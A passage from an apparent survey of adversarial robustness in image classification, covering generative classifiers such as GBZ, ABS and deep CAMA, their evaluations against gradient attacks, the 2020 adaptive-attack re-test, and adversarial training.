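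Natural images were harder to classify. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, GFZ and GFY got fewer than half the clean images right, so Li and colleagues used only two classes, airplanes and frogs. On clean images from these classes, the generative models reached 89% to 92% accuracy and the discriminative ones 95% to 97%. The attacks used only images that every model had classified correctly. With a budget of 0.1, large enough for a person to see the change, PGD reduced accuracy to 67% for GBZ and to 1% or less for every discriminative model. MIM reduced GBZ's accuracy to 40%.

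### Likelihood as a detector

Li and colleagues tried three detectors that let a classifier reject suspicious inputs instead of having to label them all correctly. Each was set to reject 5% of clean training images. Marginal detection rejects an image $x'$ if $p(x')$ is low. Logit detection rejects it if $p(x',y)$ is low for the label $y$ that the classifier has chosen. Divergence detection rejects it if the predicted class probabilities are unusual for that label, without using the likelihood of the image.

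On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, marginal detection caught 84% of the successful PGD attacks on GBZ, and logit detection caught 92%. On images of airplanes and frogs with a budget of 0.1, they caught only 14% and 17%. They also did poorly on MNIST against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. At the attack's most effective setting, they caught 11% and 26% of the successful attacks on GBZ. Many of the altered digits were ambiguous even to a person, such as a 4 that resembled a 9, so it is debatable whether a detector should reject them.

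Li and colleagues then designed an attack on the classifier and the detector together. On MNIST with a budget of 0.2, an attack on the classifier alone reduced GBZ's accuracy to 36%, and logit detection caught 91% of the successful attacks. When they weighted the attack mostly towards avoiding detection, the detection rate fell to 12%, but the classifier's accuracy rose to 91%. They concluded that an attacker could not beat both at once.

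They also checked for gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without making the classifier more robust. They considered masking unlikely because attacks that did not use the classifier's gradients did worse than those that did. They then built a ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier by applying GBZ to features from VGG16, a standard discriminative image network, instead of to raw pixels. It was about 90% accurate on clean images and much more robust than VGG16 in their tests, though they warned that it would probably not withstand every attack.

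### One autoencoder for each digit

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues trained a separate variational autoencoder for each of the ten digits. They called their method analysis by synthesis, or ABS. Given an image, ABS searches each autoencoder for the latent values that best reproduce it, then compares the results.

The search replaces the encoder, which Schott and colleagues used only in training because an attacker can fool it. For each digit, the program tries 8,000 random values of $z$ and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. Let $G_y(z)$ be the image that the decoder for digit $y$ draws from $z$. The score for that digit is

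$$\ell_y(x') = \max_z \left[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|G_y(z)-x'\|_2^2 - D(z)\right] + C$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the pixel noise, $C$ is a constant, and $D(z)$ is a penalty that grows as $z$ moves away from typical values. The score is high if the decoder can draw something close to the image without using strange latent values. A small constant added to each class's evidence makes the class probabilities nearly equal when no decoder can draw anything close, so the model does not give confident labels to random noise.

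Because the score depends on distance, Schott and colleagues could estimate how large a perturbation has to be before it can change the answer. Suppose the original is at distance $r$ from the best drawing of the correct digit and at distance $d$ from the nearest drawing of any other digit. A perturbation of $L_2$ size $\epsilon$ can increase the first distance to at most $r + \epsilon$ and reduce the second to no less than $d - \epsilon$. Leaving the penalty $D(z)$ aside, the correct digit wins as long as

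$$r + \epsilon < d - \epsilon, \quad\text{or}\quad \epsilon < \frac{d-r}{2}$$

If $r$ is 2 and $d$ is 5, no perturbation smaller than 1.5 can succeed. The full bound is somewhat lower because it assumes the smallest possible penalty for the wrong digit.

The bound applies to every possible attack, provided that the search has found the nearest drawing of each wrong digit. It averaged 0.69 over the MNIST test images, compared with 0.48 for the best earlier guarantee that Schott and colleagues cite. Their own attacks needed a median perturbation of 2.3, so the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification probably lies between 0.69 and 2.3 for a typical image. Even a guaranteed bound covers only perturbations up to its own size. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues on certified defences, in which the perturbations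 exceed the certified size but are still imperceptible to people.

### Results under three norms

Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on each model and kept the most successful one for each image. They compared ABS with an ordinary network and with the adversarially trained network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), then the strongest defence. They also tested Binary ABS, which first rounds every pixel to black or white. Each table cell gives accuracy at the stated budget and the median size of the smallest successful perturbation.

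| | Ordinary network | Adversarial training | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| $L_2$, budget 1.5 | 8% / 1.1 | 35% / 1.4 | 80% / 2.3 | 39% / 1.3 |
| $L_\infty$, budget 0.3 | 0% / 0.08 | 88% / 0.34 | 8% / 0.23 | 77% / 0.44 |
| $L_0$, budget 12 pixels | 19% / 9 | 0% / 4 | 78% / 22 | 82% / 36 |

The adversarially trained network did best against $L_\infty$ attacks of size 0.3, the kind it was trained to resist. It did much worse against attacks in the other norms, and under $L_0$ it was less robust than the ordinary network. ABS was trained without any attacks and did well under both $L_2$ and $L_0$.

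ABS did badly under $L_\infty$, as expected for a model that compares images by $L_2$ distance. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 allows an $L_2$ distance of up to 8.4, more than five times the $L_2$ budget in the table. Binary ABS did far better because most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, so rounding them to black or white removes a change of 0.3. But an ordinary network with the same rounding kept 64% accuracy, so the rounding probably accounts for most of Binary ABS's 77%.

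The perturbations that fooled ABS also made sense to people. They tended to produce digits halfway between the original class and the wrong one, while those that fooled the adversarially trained network were clearly visible but meaningless.

Schott and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker cannot easily compute gradients through the search, which might have given ABS an unfair advantage. They tried to compensate with estimated gradients, attacks that use only the classifier's decisions, and a new attack designed for ABS. ABS also did not scale. It requires a full search for every class and every image, and a preliminary version reached only 54% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

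### How little the label contributes

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, offered an explanation for why success on MNIST might not carry over to photographs. Training a generative model means minimising the negative log-likelihood, which splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(x,y) = -\log p(x) - \log p(y|x)$$

A model that ignores the label and guesses evenly among ten classes loses $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, on the second part. For the first part, their CIFAR-10 models used about 3.5 bits for each of an image's 3,072 colour values, or nearly 11,000 bits. Ignoring the label adds about 0.03% to the total, which a slightly better model of fur or grass can easily offset.

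Fetaya and colleagues tested this with flow models, which use an invertible network to compute the likelihood exactly, so the gap between the ELBO and the true likelihood cannot explain the results. Their model, trained on likelihood alone, classified 97% of clean MNIST digits correctly but only 57% of CIFAR-10 images. Giving the label extra weight in training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 83% but made the likelihood slightly worse.

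Likelihood remains a poor detector even when it is given extra weight. A classifier can be 99.999% sure of a label when the image is about 20 bits more probable under that class than under any other. Likelihoods vary between ordinary images by far more than 20 bits, so an image paired with a wrong label does not look unusually improbable. This undermines logit detection, which relies on a cat labelled as a dog having an unusually low $p(x',y)$.

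They then blended pairs of real images from different classes, moving gradually from one image to the other. A good model should assign a low probability to a half-and-half mixture. The model did so on MNIST, where only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs stayed above the rejection threshold throughout, but on CIFAR-10 all 1,179 pairs stayed above it. The CIFAR-10 blends were slightly more probable on average than the real photographs, although the same threshold rejected 21% of real test images.

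The boundary attack starts from an image of another class and moves towards the image under attack, using only the classifier's decisions. When it also had to evade the detector, it failed on every MNIST image and succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. A version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that also targeted the detector succeeded on at most 6% of the CIFAR-10 images. An evaluation using only that attack would have greatly overstated the defence's robustness on CIFAR-10.

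To test whether MNIST was easy because of the digits themselves, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The model still classified the digits well, getting 98% of the clean images right, but blended images were as probable as real ones, just as on CIFAR-10. Likelihood fails when images contain a lot of detail unrelated to the class, and plain MNIST has very little.

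### Why a near-perfect model can still fail

Fetaya and colleagues proved, using a ball in many dimensions, that a generative model close to the true distribution is not necessarily robust. In their example, nearly all of class 0 lies in a thin shell just outside radius 1, with a tiny share inside. Class 1 lies mostly in a distant shell, with an even smaller share inside radius 1. A point inside radius 1 therefore almost certainly belongs to class 0.

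The model is exact for class 1, but it spreads class 0 evenly over the inner ball and its shell. This barely changes the distribution, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. For example, if there are 1,000 dimensions, the shell is 0.1 thick, and the inner ball holds one in ten thousand class 0 points and one in a million class 1 points, then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and the true distribution is below 0.01 in both directions. But the model places only about $10^{-41}$ of class 0 inside radius 1, so it assigns every point there to class 1 with near certainty.

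An attacker can take almost any example of class 0, which makes up about half of the data, and move it inward by at most 0.1. This changes the model's answer but not the true class. It also raises the likelihood under the model, so a detector that looks for improbable inputs misses the attack. Real images may not behave this way, and the example shows only that a good fit does not by itself protect a model from such attacks. Fetaya and colleagues left open whether the models or the data cause the problem. They also described the MNIST results of Schott and colleagues as proof that generative classifiers can be very robust in practice.

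### The re-test of 2020

By 2020 nearly every new defence was published with results against adaptive attacks, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they examined, which were recent work from leading conferences. One was the GBZ classifier of Li and colleagues, in both its MNIST version and its ten-class CIFAR-10 version built on VGG16 features. Tramèr and colleagues did not test the airplane-and-frog version.

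Tramèr and colleagues brought the accuracy of both classifiers below 5%, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The original MNIST figures were about 32% under PGD and 6% under MIM, so the drop is large from the first but small from the second. More importantly, they fooled the classifier and the detector together, which the earlier work had concluded an attacker could not do. Against divergence detection, the best of the three detection methods, they succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, each altered image fooled both in 90% of attempts, and in 100% once they removed the classifier's randomness.

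They also found out why the earlier attacks had struggled. GBZ's score for each class combines several terms, but only the term from the small network that predicts the label from $z$ differed much between classes. The reconstruction error, which should have shown when an image did not fit a class, was nearly the same for every class. The decision therefore came almost entirely from a part of the model that works much like a discriminative classifier. This agrees well with the argument by Fetaya and colleagues that the label contributes little to the likelihood.

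The noise from using only ten samples had made the classifier harder to evaluate. The classifier misclassified the same unaltered MNIST image in 5% to 10% of repeated attempts, so an attacker could sometimes succeed just by resubmitting an image.

### What adaptive evaluation requires

Li and colleagues used several attacks, checked for gradient masking and designed an attack on their own detector, but their evaluation still missed the weakness. Tramèr and colleagues often saw evaluations fail like this. Defenders tended to reuse attacks that had worked on earlier defences, without asking what made the new defence different. More attacks of the same kind do not help much, because they tend to fail for the same reason. Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automatic procedure can replace studying each defence and working out which parts its decisions depend on.

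Some signs that an attack is too weak can be seen without running a new one. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any MNIST image a uniform grey, which leaves no digit to recognise, so a working attack should bring accuracy to about zero. PGD with that budget still left GBZ at 12% accuracy. The large gap between PGD and MIM was another sign that PGD was not finding the worst perturbations.

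Tramèr and colleagues claimed only that the evidence for the defences was inadequate, not that the ideas behind them were worthless. Their guidelines became a standard that new defences have to meet. According to *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), the guidelines greatly reduced the number of weak defences that attract attention, and adversarial training is one of the few methods that have kept any advantage under them.

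They did not test ABS but suggested that readers do so as an exercise. The evidence for its MNIST results therefore comes mainly from the attacks that Schott and colleagues ran themselves and from their estimated lower bound.

Later researchers also combined discriminative features with a generative classifier. Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024) compared a new model of this type with GBZ on VGG16 features in *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*. GBZ was more robust than plain VGG16 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the new model was more robust still, with about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at a budget of 0.1. But they relied on FGSM and PGD, the kind of test that had made GBZ look robust in 2018. They also note that a classifier built from invertible networks by Mackowiak and colleagues did not fully stop the Carlini–Wagner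 attack on the much larger ImageNet dataset.

Zhao and colleagues' new model has a separate variable for the manipulation, an idea they took from Deep CAMA, Zhang and colleagues' causal model. Li and colleagues had already suggested something similar. They pointed out that Dalvi and colleagues had made naive Bayes more secure by building knowledge of the attack into it, and proposed looking for an efficient way to do the same with deep generative classifiers.

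## Deep CAMA and its separate variable for manipulation, 2020 to 2025

The deep generative classifiers of 2018 had no variable for the manipulation. In 2020, Zhang and two colleagues added one in a model they named deep CAMA (deep causal manipulation augmented model). One of them, Yingzhen Li, had led the earlier work on deep Bayes classifiers. The team wanted a classifier that could handle manipulations missing from its training data, such as an off-centre digit when every training digit was centred.

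The usual remedy is to add manipulated examples to the training data, but this can make a network worse at handling other manipulations. When Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary network on digits shifted in one direction, it did worse on digits shifted in the other direction than a network trained only on clean digits. A wider network had the same problem. Convolutional networks tolerate shifts better by design, but training one on vertical shifts still reduced its accuracy on horizontal ones, while training on horizontal shifts had little effect on its accuracy on vertical ones. Because nobody can list every manipulation in advance, Zhang and colleagues looked for a model that could learn a new one when it appeared.

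### What an adversary can and cannot change

Zhang and colleagues divide the causes of an input into the class $y$, the manipulable causes $m$, and all other causes $z$. The manipulable causes are those that someone could change artificially. For a handwritten digit, $y$ is the digit, $m$ might be its position and rotation, and $z$ might be the writer's style. In medical data, $z$ might include a patient's genes.

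A valid manipulation changes $m$ but not $y$ or $z$. Changing $y$ would change the right answer, so a classifier that gave the new answer would not be wrong. An edit that turns a 4 into a 9 is therefore not valid, however few pixels it changes. The adversary cannot change $z$, by definition.

They write such a change in Judea Pearl's do-notation, which separates forcing a variable to take a value from merely observing that value. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of frog and airplane photographs, and 90% of the frogs but only 10% of the airplanes have a green background. A photograph with a green background then shows a frog with probability 0.9. But if someone pastes a green background into every photograph, green tells us nothing, and the probability is 0.5. In symbols,

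$$p(\text{frog}\mid m=\text{green}) = 0.9, \qquad p(\text{frog}\mid do(m=\text{green})) = 0.5$$

The intervention cuts the link from the class to the background, but it does not change $p(x'|y,z,m)$, the factor that describes what a frog looks like against green. Philosophers of causation call this property modularity, meaning that an intervention on one cause does not change the mechanism that turns causes into effects. The distribution $p(x'|y)$ does change, because it averages over $m$. A classifier that has learned only $p(x|y)$ from clean data therefore makes errors, while one that has learned the full mechanism only has to infer the new $m$.

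### The model, step by step

Deep CAMA draws the three causes independently, following the factorisation $p(y)\,p(z)\,p(m)\,p(x'|y,z,m)$ from the first section. In the MNIST version, $z$ has 64 dimensions and $m$ has 32. Separate networks turn $y$, $z$ and $m$ into feature vectors, and another network merges them into an image. This separation allows an operator to later retrain the part that handles $m$ without changing the rest.

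Going from an image back to its causes takes two inference networks:

$$q(z,m|x',y) = q(z|x',y,m)\;q(m|x')$$

The network that infers $m$ takes only the image as input, not the class. This is a simplification, because the model implies that the class and the manipulation depend on each other once the image is known. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so an image of that shape is either an unrotated 9 or a rotated 6. Ideally the inferred rotation would differ between the two classes, but $q(m|x')$ is the same distribution for both.

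Training depends on whether an example is clean or altered. For clean examples, Zhang and colleagues set $m$ to zero and maximise an ELBO that involves only $z$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,y,m=0)}\left[\log \frac{p(x|y,z,m=0)\,p(y)\,p(z)}{q(z|x,y,m=0)}\right]$$

For altered examples, the program infers $m$ together with $z$ and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z,m|x',y)}\left[\log \frac{p(x'|y,z,m)\,p(y)\,p(z)\,p(m)}{q(z|x',y,m)\,q(m|x')}\right]$$

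The full training objective is a weighted average of the two. The designer has to know which training examples are altered, but not how. If the designer knows the manipulation, the model can take $m$ as given instead of inferring it, although the experiments did not use this option.

To classify $x'$, the program draws one value of $m$ from $q(m|x')$. For each class $y$ it then draws $K$ values of $z$ and computes the score

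$$\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p(x'|y,z_k,m)\,p(y)\,p(z_k)}{q(z_k|x',y,m)}$$

A softmax turns the scores into class probabilities. All the classes share the same draw of $m$, so the probability of the manipulation cancels out of the comparison. This saves computation, but the general formula weighs every combination of class and manipulation instead of relying on one draw. With the ambiguous 9, a draw meaning "unrotated" favours 9 and one meaning "rotated" favours 6. The prediction therefore depends on the draw, when it should depend on how often people write each digit and how often anyone turns one upside down.

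### What the manipulation network learns from clean data

The paper's appendix derives the clean-data objective by applying $do(m=0)$ to the inference networks as well as to the model. This removes $q(m|x)$ from the objective, so training on clean data alone never adjusts the network that infers $m$. In the MNIST version, this network shares no layers with the one that infers $z$, so it keeps its random initial parameters. The part of the decoder that handles $m$ receives only zeros during training, so it isn't trained to handle other values.

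But when the program classifies an image, it draws $m$ from that untrained network, so the manipulation variable is in effect a source of noise until someone fine-tunes the model. The rest of the model is a conditional variational autoencoder, whose decoder receives the class as well as $z$. Any robustness that deep CAMA has at this stage must come from its generative structure or from the noise, not from a learned model of manipulation.

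On vertically shifted digits, deep CAMA trained on clean data did only slightly better than an ordinary network before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their model is competitive on unseen manipulations without fine-tuning, not that it is more robust.

### Fine-tuning on unlabelled test inputs

Fine-tuning takes place after deployment, when altered inputs start to arrive without labels. Since the class is unknown, the program adds up the bounds for all the classes:

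$$\text{ELBO}(x') = \log \sum_{y} \exp\left[\text{ELBO}(x',y)\right]$$

This is a lower bound on $\log p(x')$. Raising it makes the altered inputs more probable under the model, whatever their classes. The program updates only the two networks for $m$, one in the decoder and one for inference. What the model has learned about digits and writing styles stays fixed, so the $m$-networks have to account for whatever is new in the images. The objective also includes a weighted term for the labelled training data, so that the model still fits clean inputs.

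During fine-tuning, the model's own class probabilities determine how much each class contributes to the gradient. Suppose the bound for an image is −100 if it is a 3 and −103 if it is an 8. The model then gives the 3 a probability of 95%, and the gradient of the sum puts 95% of its weight on explaining the image as a 3. The $m$-networks learn what the manipulation does to a 3 if the image really is one, but if it is an 8, they mostly learn a manipulation that would make a 3 look like this image. Fine-tuning should therefore work best when the model still classifies many of the altered inputs correctly, or when its errors vary enough to cancel out.

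Fine-tuning also requires a batch of inputs that share a manipulation, because the networks can learn little about a shift from a single off-centre digit but can detect the pattern in a hundred digits shifted the same way. In one test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on horizontal and vertical shifts together, so a batch can contain more than one kind of manipulation if it has enough examples of each. An operator whose inputs come from many adversaries, each using a different manipulation, may never collect such a batch. Fine-tuning also gives those adversaries some influence over the model's parameters, which makes a form of poisoning possible, although the fixed networks and the retained training data limit the damage.

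### Shifted digits

Fine-tuning on unlabelled digits with the same kind of shift as the test digits clearly improved deep CAMA's accuracy. Most experiments used half of the altered test data, but 1%, or about 100 of the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set, was enough for the model to learn a vertical shift.

Fine-tuning on vertical shifts did not change the model's accuracy on horizontally shifted digits, although Zhang and colleagues also say that the model generalises to unseen shifts after fine-tuning on a different kind. It at least did no harm, whereas training the ordinary network on shifted digits made it less accurate elsewhere. The robustness comes from seeing examples of the manipulation, which need not be labelled.

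Deep CAMA became much more accurate on vertically shifted digits when it was trained on them along with clean digits. Fine-tuning further improved accuracy by a wide margin when the shifts were large. Training on horizontal shifts did not reduce its accuracy on vertical ones.

This version also separated position from style to some extent. Given a shifted digit, the program could infer $z$, set $m$ to zero and generate the image again. The result was the same digit in the centre of the image, an estimate of the input before the shift. But the training data contained both clean and shifted digits, labelled as clean or shifted. Whether a model could separate $z$ from $m$ without such labelled data is a question of identifiability.

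### Gradient attacks on images

Zhang and colleagues used FGSM and PGD to attack the models trained only on clean MNIST digits. Deep CAMA was much more robust than an ordinary network, and fine-tuning raised its accuracy on attacked digits by another 20 to 40 percentage points without reducing accuracy on clean digits.

In the attack tests, Deep CAMA was fine-tuned on all of the attacked images, without labels, so the adversarial examples had to exist before fine-tuning began. The attacks therefore targeted the original model, not the updated one that classified the images. An adaptive attacker would anticipate the fine-tuning and either attack the updated model or choose perturbations that make the update fail. The gains show only that fine-tuning can undo attacks that do not anticipate it.

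The robustness before fine-tuning is also hard to interpret, because the manipulation network was untrained then. Its random draws of $m$ change the class scores and gradients between runs, much like the sampling noise that made GBZ hard to evaluate.

As in 2018, the full CIFAR-10 collection was too hard for an autoencoder-based classifier, so Zhang and colleagues used only airplanes and frogs. They trained deep CAMA on clean images and on images with added Gaussian noise, so the manipulation network did learn something in this experiment. On clean images, deep CAMA was 88.85% accurate, compared with 95.60% for a convolutional network.

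Deep CAMA was again more robust than the convolutional network under both attacks. Fine-tuning added 5 to 8 points, far less than on MNIST, and PGD with a budget of 0.2 also defeated the fine-tuned model. The self-guided update may explain this, since the model classifies few images correctly under a strong attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that a better generative model of natural images would make deep CAMA more robust.

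### Measurement data and the causal graph

For images, the causal graph is so simple that it hardly affects the calculation. It does more work in a second version of deep CAMA, for tables of measurements. To predict $y$ from measured variables, a model needs only its direct causes $a$, its effects $x$, and the other causes of those effects, $c$, which statisticians call co-parents. The model becomes

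$$p(a)\,p(m)\,p(z)\,p(c)\,p(y|a)\,p(x|y,c,z,m)$$

Suppose a doctor uses a thermometer reading $x$ to decide whether a patient has an infection $y$. The thermometer reads 37 degrees for a healthy person, an infection adds 2, and a hot room adds $c$. In the training data, $c$ is never above 0.5, so any reading over 38 means an infection. Now a patient in a room that adds 2 degrees has a reading of 39. The generative classifier uses $c$ to predict a reading of 39 for a healthy patient and 41 for an infected one, so it classifies the patient as healthy. A discriminative network also receives $c$, but training does little to make it use $c$, because the reading alone is enough to identify infections in the training data.

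If the model has learned $p(x|y,c)$ perfectly, changes to $c$ cannot mislead it, because Bayes' rule uses $c$ only through that mechanism (leaving $m$ and $z$ aside):

$$p(y|a,x,c) = \frac{p(y|a)\,p(x|y,c)}{\sum_{y'} p(y'|a)\,p(x|y',c)}$$

This is the clearest case of causal knowledge providing robustness without fine-tuning. In practice, the network must also be accurate for values of $c$ outside its training range, which the formula does not guarantee.

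Zhang and colleagues knew of no real data set with a known causal graph, so they generated 1,000 examples from their own graph, using quadratic functions and Gaussian noise. The data had five classes, ten effects and five co-parents, and were split into 450 examples for training, 50 for validation and 500 for testing. As they shifted the co-parents further, the discriminative network's accuracy fell sharply, while deep CAMA's changed much less. When they shifted the effects directly, as might happen if two hospitals used different pain scales, deep CAMA was more robust even before fine-tuning, which helped further. It also did better under gradient attacks restricted to the effects and co-parents.

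In these tests, deep CAMA used the same graph that generated the data. Other tests gave it a wrong graph. When some of the effects were mislabelled as co-parents, its accuracy fell, though it stayed more robust than the discriminative network as long as there were few mistakes. A harsher test swapped effects with co-parents. Swapping one pair made little difference, but swapping several made the model significantly less robust. An operator who does not know the graph would have to rely on domain experts or on algorithms that infer causes from data, and both can be wrong.

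### The reviewers' objections

Three of the four NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Zhang and colleagues praised the idea of fine-tuning at test time, and the fourth praised the model and the range of experiments, but all four raised objections. The first reviewer argued that the image version of deep CAMA is a conditional variational autoencoder with a two-part latent space, and that the paper had not shown that the split is necessary. In the reviewer's view, an ordinary autoencoder might learn to separate the manipulation without it, and $z$ might still encode some of what belongs in $m$. The reviewer also called a plain discriminative network a weak baseline.

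In response, Zhang and colleagues added comparisons with a conditional variational autoencoder and with a deep variational information bottleneck, which compresses the image into a narrow random code before predicting the label. Both did much worse than deep CAMA under PGD but came close to it on vertical shifts. Zhang and colleagues also argued that their contribution went beyond the split, because earlier models of this kind had no test-time fine-tuning and could not handle a general causal graph.

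The reviewer did not change the original assessment. The results on shifts were "very tight", and the two new baselines had not received the fine-tuning that gave deep CAMA most of its advantage. Another problem is that both baselines predict the label discriminatively. The paper does not include the decisive comparison, which would be with the same generative classifier without $m$, fine-tuned on the same unlabelled images. The experiments show that generative structure and fine-tuning help, but not how much the separate manipulation variable adds.

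Another reviewer of Zhang and colleagues pointed out that a discriminative network trained on both horizontal and vertical shifts would probably handle both. That is likely, but the model was meant for manipulations that nobody foresaw. The same reviewer noted that the model was still far less robust to adversarial attacks than the best defences, and that the tasks were mostly toy problems. A more favourable reviewer thought that the ordinary network's trouble with shifts might be due as much to its architecture as to a lack of causal reasoning.

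The meta-reviewer accepted the paper by Zhang and colleagues but called its causal side "somewhat decorative". In the image model, no arrow points into $m$, so forcing $m$ to zero and observing $m = 0$ give the same distribution. Removing the do-notation would therefore not change any calculation. The criticism is correct about the formulas, but the causal view still gives a reason for leaving out a link from $y$ to $m$ that may exist in the training data.

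The meta-reviewer also suspected that deep CAMA looked robust because it was inaccurate. A model that classifies fewer than half of the clean CIFAR-10 images correctly has few correct predictions for an adversary to change. The two-class experiment is partial evidence against this explanation, since deep CAMA's accuracy on clean images was only about 7 points below the convolutional network's. But separating airplanes from frogs is much easier than separating ten classes, and the paper contains no evidence that the advantage would persist in a model with competitive accuracy on natural images.

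### Manipulations that depend on the class

Deep CAMA's most serious limit is that Zhang and colleagues designed it for manipulations that do not depend on the class. They list class-dependent manipulations as future work.

In the background example, an intervention cuts the natural link between the class and $m$, but an adversary who knows the class can create a new one. Suppose he wants a classifier to mistake airplanes for frogs, so he pastes a green background behind every airplane and leaves the frogs alone. All the airplanes and 90% of the frogs then have green backgrounds. If there are equal numbers of each, a photograph with a green background has a 0.9/1.9, or 47%, chance of showing a frog, and any other photograph must show a frog. A model in which $m$ is independent of $y$ would give 50% in both cases. It would avoid the original error of 90% but miss the evidence that the adversary's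 choice provides.

The spam filters of 2004 and 2018 got most of their benefit from this kind of evidence. Deep CAMA's assumption suits accidental shifts, or an adversary who alters everything in the same way, better than a spammer who alters only his own mail. Replacing $p(m)$ with $p(m|y)$ would be a small change to the formula, but the model would need to learn that distribution from labelled examples of real attacks, or from assumptions like ACRA's about the adversary's aims.

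Another reason gradient-based attacks fall outside the design is that FGSM and PGD choose each perturbation using the image's class and the parameters of the classifier under attack, so $m$ depends on both. Zhang and colleagues also warn that such a perturbation might change the true class, in which case it would not be a valid manipulation. They tested the attacks because other researchers expect it, but their causal argument gives no reason to expect robustness against them.

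They mention two other limits. A single variable $m$ covers every kind of manipulation, so the model does not learn shifts and rotations as separate causes. Manipulations also change over time, so a deployed model would have to keep adapting as new ones appear, and the experiments did not test this.

### Adding pretrained image features

Deep CAMA's low accuracy on ten-class CIFAR-10 came from having to model raw pixels. In *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this by attaching a similar generative classifier to a pretrained network. Given $y$, $z$ and $m$, their decoder has to reproduce both the image and the features that VGG16 extracts from it, and these features make the classifier more accurate than it would be with pixels alone. The paper is the 2025 revision, under a new title, of the ensemble paper that compared its model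 with GBZ. The journal *Machine Learning* published the work in 2025 under the original title.

In the first version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues report 92.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 70.1% on CIFAR-100 for a hybrid model that takes its features from VGG16's convolutional layers. Deep CAMA stayed below 50% on both datasets. FGSM reduced the hybrid's accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at every perturbation budget up to 0.2. Under PGD, the hybrid stayed above 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.05, while plain VGG16 fell below 20% at smaller budgets. The hybrid lost more accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100 but still did better than every baseline.

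Taking features from deeper layers raised clean accuracy slightly, to 93.0% on CIFAR-10, but made the model less robust. The gap in clean accuracy was much larger on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, where the shallow version reached only 47% and the deep one 69%. Zhao and colleagues did not test either version against attacks on Tiny-ImageNet, so their suggestion that the method could be both accurate and robust on larger problems is still a conjecture.

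The abstract of the revised paper by Zhao and colleagues describes the generative part as a model of "adversarial input distributions", but the equations in the first version do not support that description. To avoid the computation that adversarial training requires, Zhao and colleagues train only on clean data with $m = 0$. Their training objective, like deep CAMA's, then has no term for the network that infers $m$, yet they still draw $m$ from that network when classifying. Deep CAMA could train the network later by fine-tuning, but the hybrid has no such step. Since the hybrid is never trained on manipulated inputs, its robustness probably comes from modelling the image and the features together, or from the random draws.

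In the first version, Zhao and colleagues used standard FGSM and a 30-step PGD. These attacks were not adaptive, since neither targeted the random draws or the parts of the model that decide the label. They state that PGD used the $L_2$ norm. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an $L_2$ budget of 0.1 allows an average change of less than 0.002 in each of an image's 3,072 values, which is under half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, the same budget would allow every value to change by 0.1.

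The results also give reason to suspect that the defence masks its gradients, which makes damaging perturbations harder for attacks to find. Zhao and colleagues counted how many steps each attack needed to bring the accuracy down to 40%. An iterated version of FGSM needed all 30 permitted steps, while PGD was slow only at small budgets. FGSM normally works under the $L_\infty$ norm, and any perturbation within PGD's $L_2$ budget is also within an $L_\infty$ budget of the same size. The iterated FGSM attack therefore had more room than PGD and should have done at least as much damage. It apparently did less, which suggests that it was failing to find the perturbations that matter.

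Zhao and colleagues attribute the hybrid's robustness to its greater interpretability, and report that more interpretable models are also more robust. But two of their three measures of interpretability, the size of the perturbation an attack needs and the number of steps it takes, are measures of robustness. For the third, they replace the 30% of pixels that seem most important with an average colour, retrain the model, and record how far its accuracy falls, counting a larger fall as greater interpretability. The order of the models on this measure, the only independent one, does not match their robustness. The shallow hybrid scored highest, at 0.74, but GBZ scored 0.43, below the much less robust VGG16 at 0.48.

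## Robust training and learned models of corruption, 2017 to 2026

ACRA and deep CAMA both estimate how an input was altered before labelling it. Most robustness methods skip this step and train an ordinary discriminative classifier on altered inputs until the alterations no longer change its predictions. The designer must choose these alterations in advance. Adversarial training uses the most damaging change in a fixed set, while corruption modelling draws changes at random, as if they were accidental.

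### Training on the worst case

Standard training looks for network parameters $w$ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training, which became a standard defence after *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* in 2017, replaces every training input with its worst permitted version:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell(x',y;w)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $S(x)$ is the set of permitted versions of $x$, usually every image within a distance $\epsilon$. The maximum represents an attacker who picks the most damaging version, and the minimum represents a designer who adjusts the network in response. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a neural network, so training approximates it with PGD. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, take ten steps of 2/255 for each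 CIFAR-10 image and stay within 8/255 of the original. These steps add a lot of computation to training, but the finished network classifies an image in a single pass.

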